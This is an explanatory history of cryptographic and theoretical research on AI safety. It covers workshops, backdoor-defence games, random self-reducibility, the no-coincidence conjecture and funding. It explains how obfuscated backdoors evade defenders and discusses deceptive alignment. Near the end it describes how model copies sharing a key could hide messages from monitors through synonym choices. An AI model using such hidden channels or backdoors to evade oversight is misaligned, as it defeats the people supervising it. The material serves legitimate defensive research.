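His later paper, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. It proposes a guarantee for careful users that the output is unlikely to infringe if nothing in the way they use the model causes an infringement. The paper came out in June 2025, after the workshop, but Cohen had already presented its main ideas in his talk, so the workshop didn't start the project. He had also co-written the paper on watermarks under adaptive attack discussed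 earlier.

Two talks dealt with backdoors. Jonathan Shafer of MIT built directly on the 2022 paper and asked how to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, according to Class Central's *Mitigating Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Shafer works between learning theory and cryptography, so he is a borderline case, and including him would make the count three cryptographers out of ten. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center presented a game between an attacker and a defender, according to Class Central's *Formal Backdoor Detection Games and Deceptive Alignment in Machine Learning*. The next section covers his work. The workshop seems to have brought together people who study backdoors as cryptography and people who study them because an AI system might hide its intentions, which is probably its most useful contribution to this history.

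The remaining four talks covered policy, the origin of models and copyright law. Class Central lists them as *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, *Distortion-Free Mechanisms for Language Model Provenance*, *Open Technical Questions in Generative AI Copyright and Risk Mitigation* and *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies?*.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, appeared that November and called watermarks "a critical tool for enhancing AI safety". It probably did not come out of the workshop a few weeks earlier, because a survey that covers several kinds of media and a long list of methods usually takes longer than that to write.

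### "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs"

The third workshop of spring 2025, on 14–18 April, was the program's only workshop devoted entirely to safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on its risks, organised it with Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani. None of the four is a cryptographer by the rule above. In its announcement, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, IVADO called the workshop's flavour "futuristic" and asked how a superintelligent AI could remain safe and aligned with people.

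There were 23 talks, and Barak and Goldwasser were the only cryptographers among the speakers. The others included researchers from Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and the UK AI Security Institute, as well as David Dalrymple from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. A theorist who wanted to work on safety could have met several possible collaborators and at least one possible funder in the same week.

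Barak gave a talk called "AI Safety via Inference-Time Compute". Inference-time compute is the computation a model does while it answers. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), which is based on participants' impressions, includes his talk among those that prompted discussion of how to oversee models already in use, beyond what training can achieve. The subject fits his work at OpenAI on models that reason about safety rules before answering. Although Barak is a cryptographer, the talk doesn't seem to have been about cryptography.

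Goldwasser's talk was titled "What Can Theory of Cryptography Tell us About AI Safety", and she had set out the general argument six weeks earlier in a lecture at the University of Oxford. She described the cryptographer's usual sequence of definition, adversary, construction and proof as almost a recipe. She wanted to apply it to machine learning, where she thought even fascinating papers "very rarely define what they're doing".

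The adversary depends on the problem. It may be whoever trains on people's medical records, if the concern is privacy, or the company that sold a model, if the customer wants to verify it. Machine learning researchers used to object that their systems weren't designed to beat an adversary. She replied that AI systems are attractive targets, and that one that works against any efficient adversary deserves more confidence than one that works against a particular strategy. Sometimes the recipe ends with a proof that nobody can achieve the definition, and then one has to change either the definition or the solution.

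She said alignment didn't fit the recipe yet. She wanted to work on it and would, but she would have to define it herself because the field had words for it but no definitions. Other people might understand it differently. Her concern is close to Aaronson's worry that nobody can define what it means for an AI to be nice, though she seems more willing than he is to start from a definition that might turn out to be wrong.

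IVADO paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend. It reported that they came back impressed by, among other things, the use of cryptographic ideas in AI safety, and that Goldwasser and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute had helped to inspire links between the two fields. IVADO sponsored the event, so its account is naturally enthusiastic. Its travel grants for the semester were for active researchers in language models or related fields, and the page about them doesn't mention cryptography, so the grants were more likely to introduce language model researchers to cryptography than cryptographers to language models.

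### Did the program produce the filtering paper?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) is the paper most likely to have come out of the program. It proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters without access to a model's internals can't always stop the model from doing harm, whether they screen its prompts or its answers. Goldwasser is one of the six authors, and the full title includes "AI Alignment".

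The dates make it plausible that the paper by Ball and colleagues is linked to the April workshop. On 15 April Bengio gave a public lecture there on the dangers of AI systems that plan and act on their own, announced in IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. As an alternative, he and his colleagues had proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could also monitor more dangerous systems. Ball and colleagues argue against that second use in part of their paper. If the monitor is weaker than the system it guards, some harmful prompts will get past it, and if it is just as capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted system. Goldwasser spoke two days after Bengio. The paper's reference list includes web pages consulted on 14 May, four weeks later, so Ball and colleagues were working on the text by then.

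But Bengio's proposal had been public since February, so people could disagree with it without hearing the lecture. More importantly, Goldwasser told her Oxford audience on 4 March that she was going to work on alignment. The April workshop can't have been the source of that intention, though it might have given her an opponent to argue with or a deadline. She had also worked with one of her co-authors, Guy Rothblum, since at least 2008, so they didn't need the workshop to meet.

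The paper doesn't name the program. It lists its authors' affiliations as Berkeley, Stanford, Apple and institutions in Munich and Maryland. The acknowledgements mention Simons Foundation grants to Omer Reingold, another author, but not the Simons Institute.

Greg Gluch, another coauthor, is a better reason to connect the paper with the institute. When he spoke at MIT in October 2025, the ML and cryptography reading group introduced him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Simons Institute, working with Goldwasser. The paper lists his affiliation only as the University of California at Berkeley. If he already held the institute post in July, the institute supported the work even though the listed affiliations don't name it.

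In the same talk, Gluch presented two other results. One concerned the gap between detecting a bad answer and using extra computation to improve it. The other showed that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that carries over from one model to another. Judged by repeated work, he is the strongest example of someone pursuing AI safety from a post at the institute. However, his profile doesn't give his start date, and Goldwasser might equally have hired him through her department.

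### A cryptography program with some machine learning

Only a few cryptographers had prominent roles in the language model program. Many more did in "Cryptography 10 Years Later: Obfuscation, Proof Systems, and Secure Computation", a program the institute ran in summer 2025. None of the three subjects in its title is about AI. Its organisers included the cryptographers Elette Boyle, Yuval Ishai, Abhishek Jain and Daniel Wichs.

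Machine learning came in as a side topic. Let's Play Index's *Expedition to Obfustopia* (2025) lists at least 16 recorded sessions from the boot camp. Two are called "Crypto + ML", and two are about meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine a problem's difficulty. "Crypto + ML" could refer to backdoors and watermarks, but it could equally refer to training models on encrypted data or basing encryption on problems that are hard to learn. The two sessions do show that the organisers thought cryptographers should know something about machine learning.

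If the institute did draw new people in, this program is a likely place where it happened, because most of the participants probably hadn't worked on AI. Wichs joined the group behind the improved pseudorandom codes that same year. A summer in Berkeley would have given him plenty of chances to discuss the codes, but his expertise could have brought him into the group without the program.

The institute hasn't followed the language model program with another on the same scale. In 2026 it co-organised a workshop about turning research into policy for AI oversight, according to the events site Funcheap. The two programs running this autumn are on spectral theory and on pseudorandomness and high-dimensional expanders. Pseudorandomness overlaps with cryptography, but that program is in pure theory, and neither program covers AI safety.

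### Creating an interest or gathering people who had it

Judging by the counts, it is more likely that Goldwasser and her colleagues used the institute to bring together people who were already interested in AI safety than that the institute got cryptographers interested in it.

| Event | People counted | Cryptographers | Those with earlier work on backdoors or watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, August 2023 | 24 speakers | 0 | 0 |
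| Program, 2024–25 | 8 organisers | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment and watermarking workshop, autumn 2024 | 10 speakers | 2 | 2 |
| "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs", April 2025 | 23 speakers | 2 | 2 |

The six entries in the third column name four people, since Barak and Goldwasser each appear twice. All four had worked on backdoors or watermarks before they spoke. This is partly to be expected, because organisers invite speakers who already have relevant work to present. Newcomers would more likely have been in the audience or among the residents, whom speaker lists omit.

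Goldwasser's own history also fits the second reading. As director, she gave talks on the role of cryptography in trustworthy AI in 2020 and 2021, well before any of these events. However, the workshop held while she was director had no cryptographers among its named speakers, and by the April 2025 workshop she had stepped down and was running a research group on resilience at the institute. She could have influenced the choice of subject in either case, but her having been director isn't evidence that she did.

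The institute may have had a smaller effect on how Goldwasser presented the work. Her earlier talks were about trust, and the one in April 2025 was about AI safety. That change could have come from the workshop's theme, the growing attention to AI generally, or the results she was working on. She also kept her older interests. The abstract of her talk that October, MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), lists privacy, verification and robustness first, and she promises to discuss the limits of AI safety only "If time permits".

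Outsiders can't trace some of the institute's influence. Two residents might talk over lunch and publish two years later from different universities, without mentioning where they met. Someone in Toronto might watch a recording and change their thesis topic. The most useful evidence would be about the fellows, especially those who came to Berkeley in summer 2025 to work on obfuscation or proof systems. The case for the first reading would be much stronger if some of them had never written about AI before, published on backdoors or watermarks afterwards, and credited conversations there in their papers. Theory papers often take a year or more to appear, so 2026 and 2027 would be reasonable years to look for them.

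## The Alignment Research Center and the problem of defending against backdoors

In autumn 2024, two groups published papers on defending against undetectable backdoors. One group included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The other included Jonathan Shafer and three cryptographers, two of whom had co-written the 2022 backdoor paper. Hilton and Shafer both spoke about backdoors at the Simons Institute that autumn.

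Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Its researchers try to restate worries about AI as mathematical problems that people could work on without knowing much about AI. One of their early questions was how to get a model to report what it knows. For example, a model might predict what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though its internals somehow reflect the break-in. A physicist who visited in late 2025 recalled, in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), that this question had made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments.

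ARC later encountered concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the group wanted people trained in those fields "regardless of whether they have worked on AI alignment before". Aaronson had asked for a similar kind of problem in 2022, when he told his blog's readers that he would need an answerable technical question before he worked on alignment.

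### A game with a random trigger

The 2022 paper had shown that someone who inspects a model may be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore gave the defender an easier job, which is to watch the model at work and flag the suspicious input when it arrives. They define success through a game:

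1. The attacker picks a distribution D over inputs and an honest function f, which labels each input 0 or 1. The function must come from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must almost always agree with f but differ on the trigger:

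$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$

4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender may read the function's full description. The trigger x* is random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could win too easily. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose the function that outputs 1 on x*, then "backdoor" it by moving the 1 to another input. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see a function with a single 1 and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0.

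If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends mostly on the class's *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

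where Θ hides a constant factor. Take d = 1,000. If the attacker may change the function on one input in a million, the defender loses about one game in a thousand, give or take that constant. If the attacker may change one input in a thousand, the defender may do little better than guess. To see why, let D contain only 1,000 points that the class can label in every way. The attacker flips the label of one point, and the result is as normal a member of the class as the original.

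When ε is small enough, the defender can use the suspect function to label a small random sample and then learn a new function from it. The sample will probably miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the output, so the new function should give the original function's answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the suspect function disagrees with the majority.

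The general defense takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, the defender can use it to defend that class efficiently. Learning theorists can therefore contribute immediately, using learning algorithms they already know.

### Decision trees, and a limit from obfuscation

Defending against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the honest tree checks $a$ bits to answer the trigger and the backdoored tree checks $b$, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. These make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of uniformly random inputs. An attacker limited to changing the answer on one input in a trillion, or about $2^{-40}$, therefore needs $a + b$ to be at least 40.

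Now suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep, because at most about one input in a million reaches each such leaf. The trigger is random with respect to the honest tree, so its path there is almost certainly short, but its path in the backdoored tree must be long. The defender can flag any input whose answer takes 20 questions or more. Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer.

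No such trick works for every program. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing when the class includes all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function that outputs one bit. After learning the trigger, x*, the attacker *punctures* the secret key. The punctured key still computes the function on every input except x*, where the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only that key. The attacker then writes the wrong bit for x* into the program and obfuscates it.

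The proof uses an intermediate program that has the punctured key but contains the right bit. This program computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in that bit, and the defender can't tell which value is right. If an efficient defender can't notice either change, it can't notice both. The 2022 paper had warned that indistinguishability obfuscation isn't strong enough for white-box undetectability. It is strong enough here because the attacker also chooses the honest function, and can choose one that is already obfuscated.

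Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it sees signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing. The trigger stands for an input on which the system stops cooperating. They concede that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. They are also dissatisfied with defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system in the first place. They would like more defences like the one for decision trees, but have few examples.

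### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take up the 2022 paper's problem, with the US tax authority in place of the bank. In their example, a company builds the authority a model for picking out suspicious tax returns, then sells tax evaders a small change that gets any return approved, perhaps writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". They propose cleaning the model without first checking whether it has a backdoor, and borrow Or Zamir's analogy of people washing their hands without first looking for germs.

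The method goes back to theoretical computer science of the 1980s. *Random self-reducibility* means that one can answer a question about a particular input by asking about random inputs instead. Take a program P that should add and subtract numbers modulo n (so that results wrap around, as on a clock), but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, choose a random number u and compute

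$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The u's cancel, so the result is right if all three calls to P are right. If we treat the calls as independent, the probability of this is about $0.85^3\approx0.61$. Taking the majority answer over 101 fresh values of u reduces the error rate to about 1%, without anyone having to find out which inputs P gets wrong.

The scattering matters in this example because an attacker who spoiled every sum beginning with one particular x would ruin the first call each time. The defender of a machine learning model therefore needs questions that each look like an ordinary random input on their own, because a model that is accurate on average will usually answer those correctly.

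For the same reason, Goldwasser and colleagues don't rely on the 2022 paper's remedy, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker targeting one input can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near it without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

They apply the idea to three kinds of problem. In the first, the right answers are close to a linear function of n numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes on the order of n examples.

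However, this method amplifies errors. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, a random point is typically about 99% of the way to the surface, and two such points on the same line are only about 1% of the radius apart. Extending the line back to the centre can therefore multiply small errors in the answers by about 100. If the noise in the true answers is harmless, the defender can reduce these errors by using some correctly labelled examples to measure the attacker's bias and subtract it.

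For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve. The error can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants. With 100 variables and degree 3, the factor is more than 700 million, so the model would have to be almost perfect on ordinary inputs.

For *Fourier-heavy* functions, the defender can rebuild the entire model. Any function of n yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of inputs in some set are "yes". A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity it uses has a substantial weight. An accurate model must give noticeable weight to the same parities, whatever else the attacker changed. The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which comes from work on one-way functions, to find these parities by querying the model, then estimates new weights from correctly labelled examples.

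This can give the customer something it couldn't easily have built alone. If a Fourier-heavy function has degree about log n, as decision trees of that depth do, the cleaning takes polynomial time. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples. But the untrusted model's error rate must be around $1/n^2$ or less, which for 100 inputs is about one in 10,000. There is also no particular reason to think tax fraud follows a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy rule, and the four call their results preliminary.

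### The same problem with different rules

Goldwasser and colleagues list five differences between their paper and ARC's. The table gives them, with one split into two rows.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the right answers | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input under attack | Chance | The attacker |
| Noise in the right answers | None | Allowed |
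| The defender's data | Examples labelled by the suspect model | For some methods, correctly labelled examples |
| Access to the model | Its full description | Queries only |
| What counts as success | Working out whether the honest function would have given a different answer | Giving accurate answers on average that are nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor |

They consider the definition of success perhaps the most important difference. Their defender only has to replace the attacker's choice with one that the attacker couldn't influence much, like a model the customer might have trained itself. It doesn't have to recover what an honest model would have said about a particular tax return. This goal makes sense for the tax authority, whose attacker knows exactly which returns it wants approved. ARC's rules suit someone who has the whole model but no trustworthy source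 of right answers, which is closer to the position of a developer checking a very capable AI.

Each paper cites the other as concurrent work. Both build on the 2022 paper, so that paper is a better explanation for the overlap than recruiting by ARC. The paper by Goldwasser and colleagues was published at STOC in 2025, and it fits the line of research Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan were already pursuing.

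### A conjecture for complexity theorists

The obfuscation theorem is about a program that someone deliberately made unreadable. ARC's researchers also want to know whether programs that nobody obfuscated can be just as hard to understand. In early 2025 they turned this question into a conjecture, based on a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, one would expect an explanation.

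The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses *reversible circuits*, which turn a string of 3n bits into another such string without losing information. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is roughly

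$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 10, the probability is about one in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is always such a reason, and that it's short enough to check. More exactly, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint of reasonable length makes the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no hint does. The conjecture could be true even if obfuscation is possible, because a hint could include the original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it.

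If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Few complexity theorists believe that. ARC's version allows the checker some mistakes. The post has a section explaining why theorists should find it "really compelling and deep". Earlier versions had failed for reasons a theorist would recognise. In one version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a checker could test for this well enough without a hint by trying a few random inputs.

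The post also says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith in its approach and change direction. This is unusual for complexity theorists, whose results rarely decide what anyone else does next. At least one reader took up the problem quickly, and by March 2025 *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) had used an extra assumption to derive a stronger version of the conjecture.

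### When the question makes sense for neural networks

Reversible circuits are convenient for proofs but don't look much like AI models. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, and Aaronson worked out which random neural networks could replace them. In their version, the coincidence is that the network never gives an output whose entries are all negative on a given set of inputs. This is a coincidence only if the network responds to different inputs almost independently, because a network that gives nearly the same output for every input could have the property by luck.

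Whether outputs are independent depends on the *activation function* σ, the simple nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson followed the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs from layer to layer. They found that in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, it dies away with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero on standard Gaussian noise:

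$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

ReLU fails this test because it is never negative and so has a positive average. Two responses with no correlation at one layer have a correlation of $1/\pi\approx0.32$ at the next, then about 0.49, then 0.60, and eventually become almost identical. If we subtract the average, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, from every ReLU output, small correlations instead shrink by about a quarter per layer. Tanh, which is symmetric around zero, passes without adjustment.

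The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. It also concerns untrained networks with random weights. Dunbar and Aaronson show for which networks the conjecture is worth investigating, but they don't settle it.

Aaronson doubts it is true. He suspects that when a random network has the rare property, it will usually be for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He still likes the question, because either answer would help show how much anyone can learn by looking inside a model. If Aaronson is right, he and Dunbar write, inscrutable circuits can be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

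Aaronson also took up a problem related to cryptography from Eric Neyman, then at ARC. A developer with a complete record of a model's training may be able to learn things that are hard to discover from the finished model alone. In ARC's obfuscation theorem, for example, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger. Neyman asked whether a short digest of the training record would always be as useful as the full record.

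Aaronson's possible counterexample comes from RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, let a very long number x be the training record, and let $b^x \bmod N$ be the "model" for some fixed b. Anyone who has x can compute $c^x \bmod N$ for any other c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that would also allow this, but it is unclear how to compute that remainder, or any other digest that works, without factoring N.

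### Who visited, and from which fields

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recruits mainly through visiting researcher posts, which it offers all year round and which typically last ten weeks. ARC says that most of its team members started as visitors. It looks mainly for a strong theoretical background, such as in mathematics, physics or computer science. In an earlier notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it offered visits of one to three months and expected to invite about half the visitors to join full-time. In the later *Researcher (expression of interest)*, it expected to invite between a third and a half.

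The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't seem to publish a list of its visitors, so the best evidence about their fields comes from the backgrounds of known staff and guests. In September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers. Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory and Hilton has one in set theory, according to Christiano and MATS's *Jacob Hilton* (MATS is a training program for AI safety researchers). Victor Lecomte studied computational complexity at Stanford, and Wilson Wu had worked on other approaches to interpretability, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The fifth, Mike Winer, is a physicist. George Robinson, who has since left, had specialised in algebraic number theory, according to MATS's *George Robinson*.

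Winer's case shows how personal contacts fill these posts. In 2025 he was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study and affiliated with ARC. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visit he suggested to someone he had met at a workshop on AI and physics. He made the suggestion over dinner when he gave a talk at Yale soon after the workshop. The visitor stayed for two weeks instead of the usual ten and worked on small projects chosen to suit a background in statistical physics. By the following September, Winer was on ARC's full-time staff.

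By then ARC's researchers were trying to estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. Testing a million inputs can't show that a disaster has a probability below $10^{-30}$. But if a disaster requires three independent conditions, and an analysis of the network shows that each has a probability below $10^{-10}$, then the probability of all three is below $10^{-30}$. The visitor found that the daily work consisted largely of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. A cryptographer could do this too, but it's not surprising that ARC found physicists, who are used to estimating the behaviour of large random systems.

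### How many cryptographers ARC reached

None of ARC's known staff or visitors is clearly a cryptographer by the definition used for the Simons Institute's speakers. No cryptographer co-wrote ARC's backdoor paper either, although its obfuscation proof uses a combination of tools that cryptographers had been using for about a decade. The paper acknowledges early contributions from Andrea Lincoln. She appears to be the complexity theorist of that name who has co-written work on public-key cryptography, which would make her a borderline case.

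Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and their co-author Neekon Vafa are the cryptographers who came closest to ARC's work. They listed how ARC's paper differed from theirs, but they had reached the problem on their own. Aaronson, who isn't primarily a cryptographer, took up two of ARC's problems without visiting. By then he had known Christiano for years and had already been working on alignment since 2022. ARC may have mattered more to Dunbar, who wrote a paper on its conjecture as an undergraduate, but he more likely came across the conjecture through Aaronson's group.

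ARC's location in Berkeley doesn't seem to have helped much. Its office is in Constellation, a shared workspace that the 2025 visitor heard housed fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations. Visitors can meet plenty of safety researchers there, but would have to go across town to the university or the Simons Institute to find many cryptographers.

The no-coincidence post was also written for complexity theorists, although part of it depends on a question in cryptography. It treats a random reversible circuit as a random shuffle, relying on a conjecture that such circuits are *pseudorandom permutations*, shuffles that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Hilton has said that ARC needs only a very weak consequence of that conjecture, but would probably have to abandon its own conjecture if even this consequence were false. Someone who studies pseudorandomness could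 work on the question without visiting ARC or taking any view on AI.

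## Grants and workshops from funders, governments and safety groups

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks theorists to spend ten weeks in Berkeley. Other organisations concerned with AI safety have made offers that are easier to accept, such as a grant for research at one's own university or an invitation to a two- or three-day meeting. Most of the papers on backdoors and watermarks came out before the largest of these offers, and other funders paid for at least some of those papers.

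### Who paid for the earlier papers

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. The table lists funders thanked in four of the papers discussed earlier.

| Paper | Subject | Cryptographers among the authors | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues, 2023 | Watermarks anyone can check | Yes | US Air Force |
| Gu and colleagues, 2023 | Teaching models to watermark their own text | No | Open Philanthropy |
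| Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024 | Watermarks in open models | Yes | National Science Foundation, Google, Amazon |
| Ball and colleagues, 2025 | Limits of filters | Yes | Simons Foundation |

Open Philanthropy, the only safety funder in the table, supported the machine learning group. The cryptographers relied on the kinds of grants that fund theoretical computer science in general, which often leave researchers free to change topic. A Simons Investigator award, for instance, supports a scientist rather than a project, so its holder can write about AI filters without first persuading a funder that the subject is important.

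Four papers are too few to establish who funds the whole field, but the dates support the same conclusion. Seven of the nine conference papers on backdoors and watermarks listed earlier were public by the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced its grant to Scott Aaronson's group in 2025, and the British government opened its alignment fund that July, so neither can have prompted those seven papers.

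### A theory group in Austin

Coefficient Giving's grant to the University of Texas at Austin is worth $1,650,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on its recommendation. That is $550,000 a year for research "at the intersection of AI safety and computational complexity theory". Theorists don't need laboratories, so most of it can go on people. (Coefficient Giving also funds a separate alignment group at the university, led by a linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist, as UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* reports.)

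When Aaronson announced the grant in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working with him, and he hoped to add postdocs from that August. In December 2025 he was advertising for more doctoral students and for one or more postdocs to start in autumn 2026 and stay two years. The advertisements show how he planned to use the money, but not whom he hired.

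Aaronson wanted the group to act as a "consulting shop" where anyone working on alignment could bring a problem in theoretical computer science. Eric Neyman's question about digests of a training record, described earlier, was one such problem. The arrangement suits theorists who can solve a well-posed problem but don't know which problems matter for safety. It also relies on safety researchers to notice that they have a theory problem. Aaronson conceded that after a few years he still had no systematic account of what theorists could contribute, only "a collection of vignettes".

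One of the group's main topics is *out-of-distribution generalisation*, or how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. In the 1980s, learning theorists worked out how many examples a learner needs if future inputs come from the same source as its training examples, but their theorems cover very little beyond that. Aaronson argues that alignment can be seen as a case of this problem, because any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in tests but may not keep doing so in situations the tests didn't resemble. He would like theorems that explain why models often generalise well in practice, perhaps because they rely on only a few features of the input. This work suits learning theorists more than cryptographers, since there may be no adversary and no secret key.

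Backdoors are closer to cryptography. A model might disable a hidden off switch without finding it, so Aaronson asks how to define an *unremovable* backdoor. He suggests one that a model could remove only by giving up more of its capabilities than it was willing to lose. Christ, Gunn and their co-authors had already proved a result of this form for watermarks in open models, where an attacker can remove the watermark only by changing the model enough to ruin its writing. Their attacker doesn't know where the watermark is either, but the off switch is harder to analyse because the attacker is the model itself.

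The group's best-known result so far is John Dunbar and Aaronson's 2025 paper on the neural networks for which ARC's no-coincidence conjecture makes sense. Aaronson had already announced in 2024 that he would recruit students and apply for money to work on safety, so the grant can't have turned him towards it. It more likely affected the students, who can now write a thesis on the subject with a supervisor who can pay them.

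AI safety funding may also have become more attractive because other research funding was shrinking. Aaronson had applied for several grants to continue his quantum research, but he feared for the future of the National Science Foundation, which had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded. A student who chose AI safety then might have been drawn as much by the funding as by the problem.

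One reader objected to the whole approach, worrying that theorists were shaping their research to look important in competition with engineers who were making faster progress. He cited an essay by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich on the field's values. Aaronson replied that theorists had contributed enough to computer science, including the foundation of modern cryptography, to make it worth finding out whether they could help with alignment. He also repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made when recruiting him to OpenAI. They had said that for most engineering it is enough that something worked when people tried it, but that people care much more about what they can prove when a system might behave differently once it is powerful.

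### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025. For comparison, Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund's other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, and the total reached £27 million.

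UK AISI set out to attract people from outside the field. It divided its research questions by discipline and, in *Our priority research areas*, advised readers to go straight to their own subject. A cryptographer could therefore start with the page *Information Theory and Cryptography* without reading about the rest of alignment.

Much of that page is about *steganography*, hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Developers hope to supervise AI systems by reading their output, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This would fail if models could pass hidden messages to one another or to themselves.

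Cryptographers know how to hide a message in ordinary text when there is enough choice of words. Suppose two copies of a model share a secret key, and each word of a report could equally well be either of two synonyms. The sender encrypts its message into bits that look random, then uses each bit to pick a synonym. A report of 1,000 words can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, and the choices look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A monitor who could tell the difference would have broken the encryption. An undetectable watermark works in much the same way, except that the company hides the signal.

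UK AISI asks for limits on how much a model could hide in natural language, and for proofs about defences such as having another system paraphrase the text. Research on watermarks makes the second request harder to meet, because a code that lets a watermark survive editing could also let a hidden message survive a light paraphrase. But UK AISI notes that cryptographically strong steganography usually requires more sequential computation than a language model performs internally, so it's unclear whether a model could learn it or whether training would reward doing so.

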